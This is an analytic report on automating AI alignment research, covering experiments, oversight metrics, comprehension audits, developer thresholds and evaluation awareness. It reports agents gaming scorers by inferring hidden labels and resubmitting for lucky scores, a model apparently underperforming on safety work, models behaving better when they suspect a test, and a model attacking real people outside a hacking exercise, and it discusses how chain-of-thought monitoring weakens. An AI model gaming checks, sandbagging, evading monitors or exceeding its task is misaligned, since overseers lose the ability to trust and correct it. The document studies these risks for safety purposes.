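By Amdahl's law, speeding up the easy half further would hardly help. But if AI helped people do the hard half 2.5 times as fast, the team would finish in three months, without AI having to automate that half completely.

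The answer depends heavily on how much of the work is hard to score. The team in this example can keep up with four times the old pace if that work takes no more than a sixth of its time. Leike says decisions that need research taste take up only a very small fraction of Anthropic's alignment researchers' time. If so, the plan has a good chance for now. But the fraction may grow, because Leike also expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't understand what a model is doing.

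### Anthropic's April 2026 experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which tested how well AI can do the kind of safety research that is easy to score. The researchers gave Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger model for a future AI that people can't fully check.

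The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A small model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and a model about eight times its size had to learn from those labels. The floor was the small model's own accuracy. The ceiling was the accuracy of the larger model when it learned from correct labels. The score for each method was

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

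If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and a server scored their answers without showing them the correct ones. One of the stranger methods, which kept only labels that fitted the larger model's internal grouping of similar examples, recovered 75%.

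People contributed little once the work had begun, but it helped that they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. The results got worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

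The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents. The agents worked several times as many hours as two people could in a week. They could also submit as many answers as they liked, so they used the test that produced their final score to guide their search. Testing their methods on other tasks is a fairer check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it about doubled the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

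Wen and colleagues tried only one of the methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault. The experiment provides no evidence that the methods work at scale, and only weak evidence that they fail.

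The agents also looked for ways to cheat. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but already having the correct answers helped them catch the cheating.

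People had also chosen the problem and the scoring rubric. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate. It concluded that evaluating ideas, rather than coming up with them, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

### Later tests

An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrained small open models to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Every method had to work within about 30 minutes of training on one chip, without copying a stronger model or noticeably harming general ability. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times as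 large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and see the agents as a cheap source of promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid the researchers.

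They also tried something closer to what the plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for some 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on that kind of audit, and the early version had already received some training related to alignment. Good scores on ten known failures also don't rule out other failures.

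About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. None of these became a reported result. A copy of Opus 4.8 classified the cases, so the count may miss tricks that both it and the agents treated as acceptable.

The August work addressed a different problem with a partly overlapping team, so it extends the April experiment rather than independently replicating it. By contrast, when Epoch AI tested agents on inventing a training method, the agents did poorly and overstated their results.

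### Work that is hard to judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed how automating this research could fail. His goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it would greatly speed up the remaining work.

Carlsmith worries most about work that people can't judge well. Some research aims to raise a measurable score, as in Anthropic's experiments. A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which people may argue about what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Conceptual research is harder to judge. It includes identifying dangers that nobody has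 observed yet and deciding whether all the evidence about a new model adds up to a case that it is safe. People have to rely on this work before any experiment can settle whether it is right, and people in similar fields, such as philosophy, often keep disagreeing.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. This order seems sensible, but success in string theory might not carry over to questions about future AI, where nobody has an answer to compare with.

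AI agents could do safety research badly without trying to sabotage it, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) argues that the results could be disastrous. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model being tested can read it.

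Even sound studies can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is secretly scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may count for little more than one paper, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at about 33%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model probably share more of them, and they can produce far more papers.

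Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. That would expose lucky results, but not an assumption that every copy makes. Leike's better reply is that people have made a lot of alignment research measurable, and may be able to do the same elsewhere by writing a scoring guide and refining it until agents can't easily exploit it. The August results support this for known failures, but there is less support for extending it to the hardest judgements. Leike says Anthropic made little progress on those, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for a good part of 2025. Tasks that look easy to score also involve small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results.

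### Work that a model does badly on purpose

A scheming model, one that secretly pursues power, could sabotage safety research or withhold its best work. Withholding is harder to catch, because a reviewer can find a planted error in a paper but can't tell from reading it that the model could have written a better one. Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, but poor results alone can't show whether a model is unable or unwilling to do better.

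Carlsmith thinks the first models capable of this research may well not be schemers, partly because an agent can work on a narrow problem without long-term goals of its own. If they are schemers, people might detect the scheming and train it away. As a last resort, people could use suspect models only for work that they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith considers this frightening and would do it only long enough to develop models that people can trust. This approach would suit experiments much better than conceptual work, because reasoning is hard to check even when its author is honest.

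### Too little time

Even an AI that is an excellent and honest alignment researcher could arrive too late, or the company could give it too little computing power to be of much use. Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which better AI speeds up capability research and another in which it speeds up safety research. If the first starts well before the second, people may have little time left once they can automate safety research.

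Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem, because they need to judge AI's work in many fields. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments. But Carlsmith shares Irving's worry that a mistake about safety may be much harder to recover from than a failed training run.

Chen and colleagues expect the experiments to get slower. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to run 150 trials. Adding agents would shorten this only if they could choose new experiments without waiting for earlier results. Safety research might therefore continue to progress but fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

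### Improving people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that companies instead build AI specifically to do research with people, and measure and train that skill much as they now do with coding. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and study failures together, so that both improved. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer than autonomous self-improvement because people could steer at every step, and faster because people and AI are currently good at different things.

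Their paper offers arguments rather than experiments, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, including Weston, 2026) later tested part of the idea. The researchers asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create sets of test problems for AI researchers. The problems had to be valid but difficult, so lower scores were better. Working alone, the agent made a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Given a one-sentence instruction to test whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticism, the agent made a test on which Opus 5 scored 83.1. Given a detailed plan and a set of sources that people had chosen, it made one on which Opus 5 scored 65.9.

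Human direction also helped on a second test, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, but the detailed plan lowered that score only from 90.7 to 84.4. The study includes just one run without human direction. People supplied the sources along with the detailed plan, so it isn't clear which helped more.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that starting from a researcher's idea did not improve their agents' performance, but the tasks were different. Chen's agents were trying to improve scores on tests that people had already chosen, while Meta's agent had to make the test. Current agents may need little help improving scores and a good deal of help making tests.

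Co-improvement would also help people keep their first-hand knowledge, since they would still do some of the research. But they would not necessarily learn from it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well than those who did not. Collaboration may also not remain the faster approach. Weston and Foerster argue that it is faster partly because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself, and they expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. If people then become the slowest part of every project, companies will be tempted to leave them out. Safety would be the only reason to keep people involved, and companies would have to accept the delay.

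### Handing over the choice of direction

Even an AI that matches the best experts could work under human supervision. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for a more drastic step, after which people play no meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Letting AI choose what to study while people check the results falls somewhere between the two, but people would then be much less likely to notice a question that nobody had asked.

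Before handing over that choice, people would need to know whether AI chooses well over months. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with researchers' own choices covered only the next step in a session. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from projects finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing how the agents continue the work with what the human researchers did. This test would be more informative than a survey of staff, though it can't show whether a direction the original researchers abandoned would have worked.

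People would also need to know what an agent tends to leave out of its research plans. Suppose an agent plans 100 good experiments on reducing a model's score on a deception test and none on whether the test detects deception. Each experiment could pass review while the programme still missed the main danger. Reviewers would have to see the rejected ideas as well as the chosen ones. They should also know whether the agent puts as much effort into safety questions as into capability questions of similar difficulty, and whether it would pursue a study that might show that its successor is unsafe.

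Finally, people would need to be able to go back to choosing research directions themselves. At present they can follow what the agents do, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. But they expect agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results. By then, researchers who had stopped choosing directions might be unable to tell a bad direction from a good one they didn't understand.

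The evidence so far supports letting AI choose its methods when people have set the goal and kept some of the tests hidden, but not yet letting it decide which dangers to study. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

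## Measurements and thresholds that would show oversight is being lost

A company can lose oversight of its research without anyone deciding to give it up. AI agents take over more tasks, reviewers read a little less of each change, and the models keep improving. To notice in time, developers and regulators have to measure how people and AI do the work as well as how capable the models are, and decide beforehand which results would make them act.

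Benchmark scores measure only capability. Two companies could use the same model and oversee it very differently. At one, an engineer approves each change to the training data, while at the other, agents make the changes overnight and nobody reviews them. Chan and colleagues add that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect work such as choosing between research ideas. A model may also behave better in a test than at work if it recognises the test (evaluation awareness). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

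### What a developer could track

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for the share of the research that AI does, how fast AI is improving and how well people oversee the process. Each metric can be misleading in at least one obvious way.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which work AI could soon take over | Real projects are messier than tests |
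| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How much AI really helps | Trials are slow, and people may avoid working without AI |
| Compute efficiency | How fast algorithms are improving | The gains may come from people, and appear only after the research |
| Staff surveys | Where AI helps most, including safety teams compared with others | People misjudge their own speed-up |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | A person may sign off a choice that AI effectively made |
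| Researchers' use of time | How many hours go into review | An hour of skimming counts the same as an hour of careful reading |
| Reviews of past defects | Which faults got past people and tools, and for how long | Faults that nobody ever found are missing |
| Planted sabotage | Whether monitoring catches an AI told to subvert the research | A real saboteur may use other methods |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to get round its controls | A count of zero may mean that nobody can see them |
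| Number of researchers | How many people could review the work | Headcount can rise while understanding falls |
| Division of computing power | What the company gives priority to | Some research serves both safety and capabilities |
| Capital's share of spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and salaries also change it |
| Lists of AI permissions | What agents may do without asking | Where they must ask, approval may be automatic |

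Chan and colleagues think a company that wants to track oversight can most easily start with permission lists, time records and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Reviews of past defects take the most effort. They recommend reading the metrics together, and would be especially concerned if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising.

Most of these numbers are ambiguous by themselves. Suppose staff find 40 faults in AI-written code in one month, along with half of the faults that a colleague planted as a test. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the code contained about 80 real faults. The next month staff again find 40, but only a fifth of the planted ones, which suggests about 200. The number of faults found would not show this increase.

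None of the metrics comes with a level at which the company should stop. Anthropic reports that AI at least "collaborates" in over 90% of the company's R&D work and does 26% of the work under only high-level supervision. A person still corrects and approves the results of that 26%, but can do so without understanding them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high its published figures could go before triggering limits.

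### Comprehension audits

That October 2026 paper proposes that independent auditors test understanding directly. They follow development as it happens and choose a "contribution" to examine, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution is defined by its purpose and effect, so a single one may include hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

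The team then meets the auditors for something like a thesis defence, without help from AI. Its members must thoroughly understand the contribution's design, how the implementation behaves and how they produced it. They need only good familiarity with the findings and analysis. The team passes if its members can together cover every key aspect.

If the team fails, it must pause the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

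The engineer in the earlier example approved an agent's new training-data filter because the tests passed. An ordinary check would have recorded only that a person had approved the change. An auditor could ask her what the old filter removed, how the new one decides what to keep, and which example would get past one but not the other. She would probably fail the audit, and development would stop before the next model learned from the data.

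Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which *Comprehension Audits* explains as the minimum level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty, because people are approving work they can't assess. Lin and colleagues suggest looking for this threshold with regular tests that people take unaided. Its existence is a hypothesis, and their framework does not specify how to apply it at a frontier AI company. Understanding probably fades gradually, in which case any pass mark would be partly arbitrary. Such a pass mark may still be better than none, and regulators already certify the knowledge of people who operate nuclear reactors, although engineers understand the principles behind reactors much better than anyone understands AI.

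Auditors would examine only a sample, so the audits themselves would take little staff time. Suppose a company with 1,000 technical staff completes 1,000 contributions a month, and auditors examine 20. If each audit takes four people six hours, including preparation, the total is 480 hours, or about 0.3% of the staff's working time. If nobody understands 10% of the contributions, there is an 88% chance that a random sample of 20 includes at least one of them. If the share is 1%, the chance falls to 18%. The audits would therefore be likely to detect a general decline in understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous change, unless auditors concentrated on the riskiest work.

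If a company fails an audit and its staff need two months to relearn a system, a release may slip by that long while competitors carry on. This gives managers a strong reason to want lenient auditors, and auditors who work inside the company may come to sympathise with them.

Staff could also cram for an audit by having Claude brief them the night before, but they would then be learning about the work after approving it. Auditors could give short notice and ask what would happen if some part of the design changed, which is harder to rehearse. A company might instead assign each project an explainer. This would be a good outcome if the explainer had helped direct the work and could stop it, but would achieve little if the job consisted of passing audits. The hardest case to catch may be a sincere but wrong explanation that the team got from an AI, especially if the auditors had prepared with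 the same AI.

*Comprehension Audits* cites experimental evidence from 1996 that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. If that holds here, the prospect of an audit would improve understanding even of the 98% of contributions that nobody audits, and this secondary benefit of the proposal may be larger than the main one.

### Anthropic's threshold

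Developers' own thresholds are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability or acceleration at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times this year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's current threshold for AI R&D. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. Anthropic compares that pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

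The doubling refers to model capabilities. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean researcher productivity. The difference is large, since Cotra estimates that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace.

Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. If a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on average and by 14 in the best period, a pace of 24 is more than double the average but less than double the best. Anthropic's policy at the start of the year referred to two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year, while its current policy uses the fastest sustained rate. METR's estimate depends on its baseline too. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later rise look larger than it is.

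### How the assessments changed

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. The model had already saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, shows that such a survey can rule out little. The key question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify. One of them never directly answered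 the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field. But it disagreed with Anthropic about what to look for. If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction, it could greatly accelerate progress without fully automating research. A threshold based on replacing researchers might not detect this.

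By August, Anthropic was looking for acceleration directly. Its new report covered models up to July 15, and the public version put the speed-up below twofold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner.

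As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in an October 26 filing for investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6 Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 9 Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

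Cotra and Anthropic now reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Cotra relies on progress that METR has already measured, which makes for a close case. Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so the actual pace is about 1.6 times that. On a strict reading of the policy, this falls short of a doubling, though METR's upper figure of 3 would be enough. Anthropic instead relies on expected progress, which its policy allows. But as Zinner points out, the company has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

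Outside checks on these judgements still depend heavily on Anthropic. The company could have vetoed METR's May review and an October review by METR staff of a different part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did not veto or redact either review. The October reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review, but had not done so for the August report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

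### What follows from crossing it

Anthropic's main plan for this stage is to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment and tougher internal testing of safeguards against misuse. It plans to describe its progress in its risk reports, which are subject to external review.

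None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy separates them from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic can still pause if it thinks it should. Zinner reports that the company is now "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Better records would do little to help people judge the work. Anthropic warns in its filing that some processes may become hard for any person or group to "understand and control". A comprehension audit would test whether this has happened, but the company can carry out its stated plans without one.

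Other developers have set their warnings at different levels. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it helped every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach the higher one was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company that doubled its pace could therefore meet Anthropic's condition and still be far from OpenAI's higher threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework described AI that made progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but gave no number. A regulator therefore could not assume that "crossed its threshold" meant the same thing at all three companies.

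### Doubts about red lines

A red line is a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Agreeing on one is difficult even among people who take the danger seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. The participants were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

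The abstract of Field and colleagues' study reports that 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits* cites a lower count from a figure in the same study, where 14 of 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The two counts may measure slightly different things. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers for their figures, with "unsure" as an option, while the first author identified the broader themes by hand. Both counts come from a small group that was unusually interested in the subject. The researchers invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on related topics.

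One participant objected that making red lines more concrete also makes them "more decoupled" from the danger. Anthropic's experience supports this. A survey question about replacing an entry-level researcher was fairly concrete, but it missed the danger of acceleration without full automation. A doubling of progress is closer to the concern, but people with the same data can disagree about whether it has happened.

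That is a reason to use several imperfect limits, and perhaps to tie milder responses to the vaguer ones. It also helps explain the support for transparency, since people can share measurements before they agree on what to do about them. Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, outsiders who test only public models will miss the systems that matter most.

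### Measuring early enough

A threshold based on completed progress is crossed only some time after research speeds up. Suppose a company's models normally gain 2.5 points a quarter on some index, and the pace doubles. If each score is uncertain by about three points, the extra 2.5 points in the first quarter could be noise. By the end of the second quarter, the extra five points are more convincing. The research behind the first of those models ended before its training began, perhaps three months before the first quarter. If an outside review then takes four months, it ends 13 months after the research sped up.

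The real delay at Anthropic was similar. Its pace picked up around October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026.

In May, METR suggested that Anthropic also report indicators that can change before a finished model shows the effect, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on various research inputs. Forecasts give even earlier warning. Early warnings will more often be wrong, so it makes sense to link them to responses that a company can easily reverse, such as extra review, and to reserve a long pause for stronger evidence.

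These indicators can show that development is accelerating, but not whether people are losing oversight. To measure that, a company could compare how long its staff take to find a planted fault with how long a change takes to become hard to undo. Suppose staff usually find a bad change to the training data within 20 hours, and changes take 48 hours to enter a training run, leaving a margin of 28 hours. If agents cut the 48 hours to 15, a typical fault will reach the model before anyone finds it, even though reviewers are as quick as before and no benchmark score has changed. The company could commit in advance to hold back such changes whenever the margin fell below, say, 12 hours. Here, that rule would take effect once changes were reaching training in under 32 hours, while staff could still catch a typical fault in time.

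## The safety research needed before the acceleration

An early warning helps only if people can respond to it. A developer that learns in March that its research is speeding up can assign more reviewers by April, but it can't develop a deception test that quickly if the test takes two years to get right. Some safety research therefore has to come before the warning. Plenty of other research can wait, because better AI will make much of the work easier, and researchers who try to do everything now may spend years on problems that a later model could solve in a week.

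### What can wait

In a paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse analyse when it makes sense to leave a problem to more capable AI. They begin with a sceptic who thinks alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while people can use an aligned one to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is sometimes right to wait for AI to do the work. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, people's own searches today help only until that AI arrives. But waiting fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, or when the chance to solve it passes before then. New institutions can take years to negotiate, however good the advice. People making decisions during an acceleration will also depend on what they learned beforehand.

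Their paper is mostly about problems other than alignment, such as who should govern space, so applying it to safety research requires one addition. Safety researchers can't assume, as the sceptic does, that people will have an aligned AI to hand their problems to, because they are still trying to find out whether an AI is aligned. A safety task therefore belongs on the early list if people need the result at the very start of an acceleration, if the work takes serial time, or if they can't trust the systems under study to do it.

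| Research task | Needed at the start? | Takes serial time? | Can people leave it to the systems under study? | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that stay informative when a model suspects a test | Yes | Some | No, the model could learn how to pass | Now |
| Interpretability tools that work on new designs | Yes | Some | Only the programming | Now |
| Safety arguments that staff can update quickly | Yes | Yes, reviewers need practice | Only the drafting | Now |
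| Model organisms (models with planted faults) | Yes | Yes, for faults that appear slowly | Partly | Now |
| Secure research environments | Yes | Yes | No | Now |
| Records of how well people review work without AI | Yes | Yes | No | Now, while people still work this way |
| Alignment methods for far superhuman systems | No | Unclear | Only with checks that people trust | Start now, finish with AI |
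| Better fixes for known faults, such as flattery | No | Little | Mostly, if the tests stay hidden | Later |

Some of these entries are rough judgements. Records of review done without AI are easy to overlook because they seem dull and nobody needs them yet. Today a company can measure how long an engineer takes to find a planted fault without AI, but in two years it may have few engineers who could take part. METR already has trouble recruiting developers who will work without AI for a trial. Tools for verifying an international slowdown would also have to be developed beforehand, because countries would need them on the first day of an agreement.

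### A list from 2024

Sam Bowman, who then led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a longer list in *The Checklist* (2024). It divides the work into three periods. In the first, developers prepare for AI that could replace people in any job done remotely, including AI research. Bowman expected most of the safety work to happen in this period. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when models reach that level and can do much of the remaining safety research. The third begins when models are far more capable than people. Bowman gave it no tasks, because by then it would probably be too late to recover from a major error.

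Bowman also warned that the second period might begin gradually and end abruptly. Anthropic now seems to be near the start of that period, with AI doing about a quarter of the company's R&D under only high-level supervision. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much of the preparation is done.

### Tests that a model may see through

Bowman expected models to learn to recognise tests, and wanted developers to prepare a separate argument that their tests still worked. Developers now need that argument, because some models already suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published its latest findings on monitoring. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure that 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports. Google's Gemini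 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can suspect a test and carry on as before, so Mythos 5.2 didn't necessarily change its behaviour in the 96% of cases where it suspected one. But evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. Suppose a model suspects a test 96% of the time and never misbehaves in 500 runs. Only 20 of those runs show what it does when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that misbehaved in a tenth of such runs would still have about a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without misbehaving. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that misbehaves in 1% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, evaluators would need about 7,500 runs in total.

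There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge model then scored how much awareness of being tested had influenced the audited model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

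*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares how often models cheated in an environment that tempted them to, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw it could exploit. It seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, although it had done far better than Opus 5.5 on the obvious traps. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but other researchers could easily repeat the comparison for every new model.

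In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. They studied an incident from July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise during an AISI test of its hacking skills. When they recreated the test in simulation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

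So evaluators can still learn a good deal from a failed test, but they learn less from a passed one than they used to. In another set of tests, AISI put models into research that an AI was already sabotaging. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urges caution about all these results because of evaluation awareness, but the 7% result for Mythos Preview is probably more trustworthy than the zero for Opus 4.7.

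Such tests would be ready if evaluators could report each result both with the model's suspicion that it is being tested raised and with it suppressed, and the two results rarely differed much. Evaluators can reduce suspicion by making tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which companies use their models. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal states during the test, as they did with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to counter awareness that a model never puts into words. Outside evaluators still lack that access, and there are no routine figures for how much suspicion changes behaviour.

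### Looking inside new designs

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. Their work becomes more important as it gets harder to monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Companies rely partly on this easier method to monitor their agents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some design changes let models reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training data made by other models can also improve models' control over what they write. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable.

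AISI has found the same trend. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

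Interpretability tools would be ready if a team could get them to work on a newly designed model within days, and had planted faults to measure how often the tools miss them. Anthropic has made some progress towards this, since it reported comparable readings for Mythos 5.2 and three earlier models. But four models from one company may have a lot in common, and the scores came from a judge model that could make mistakes.

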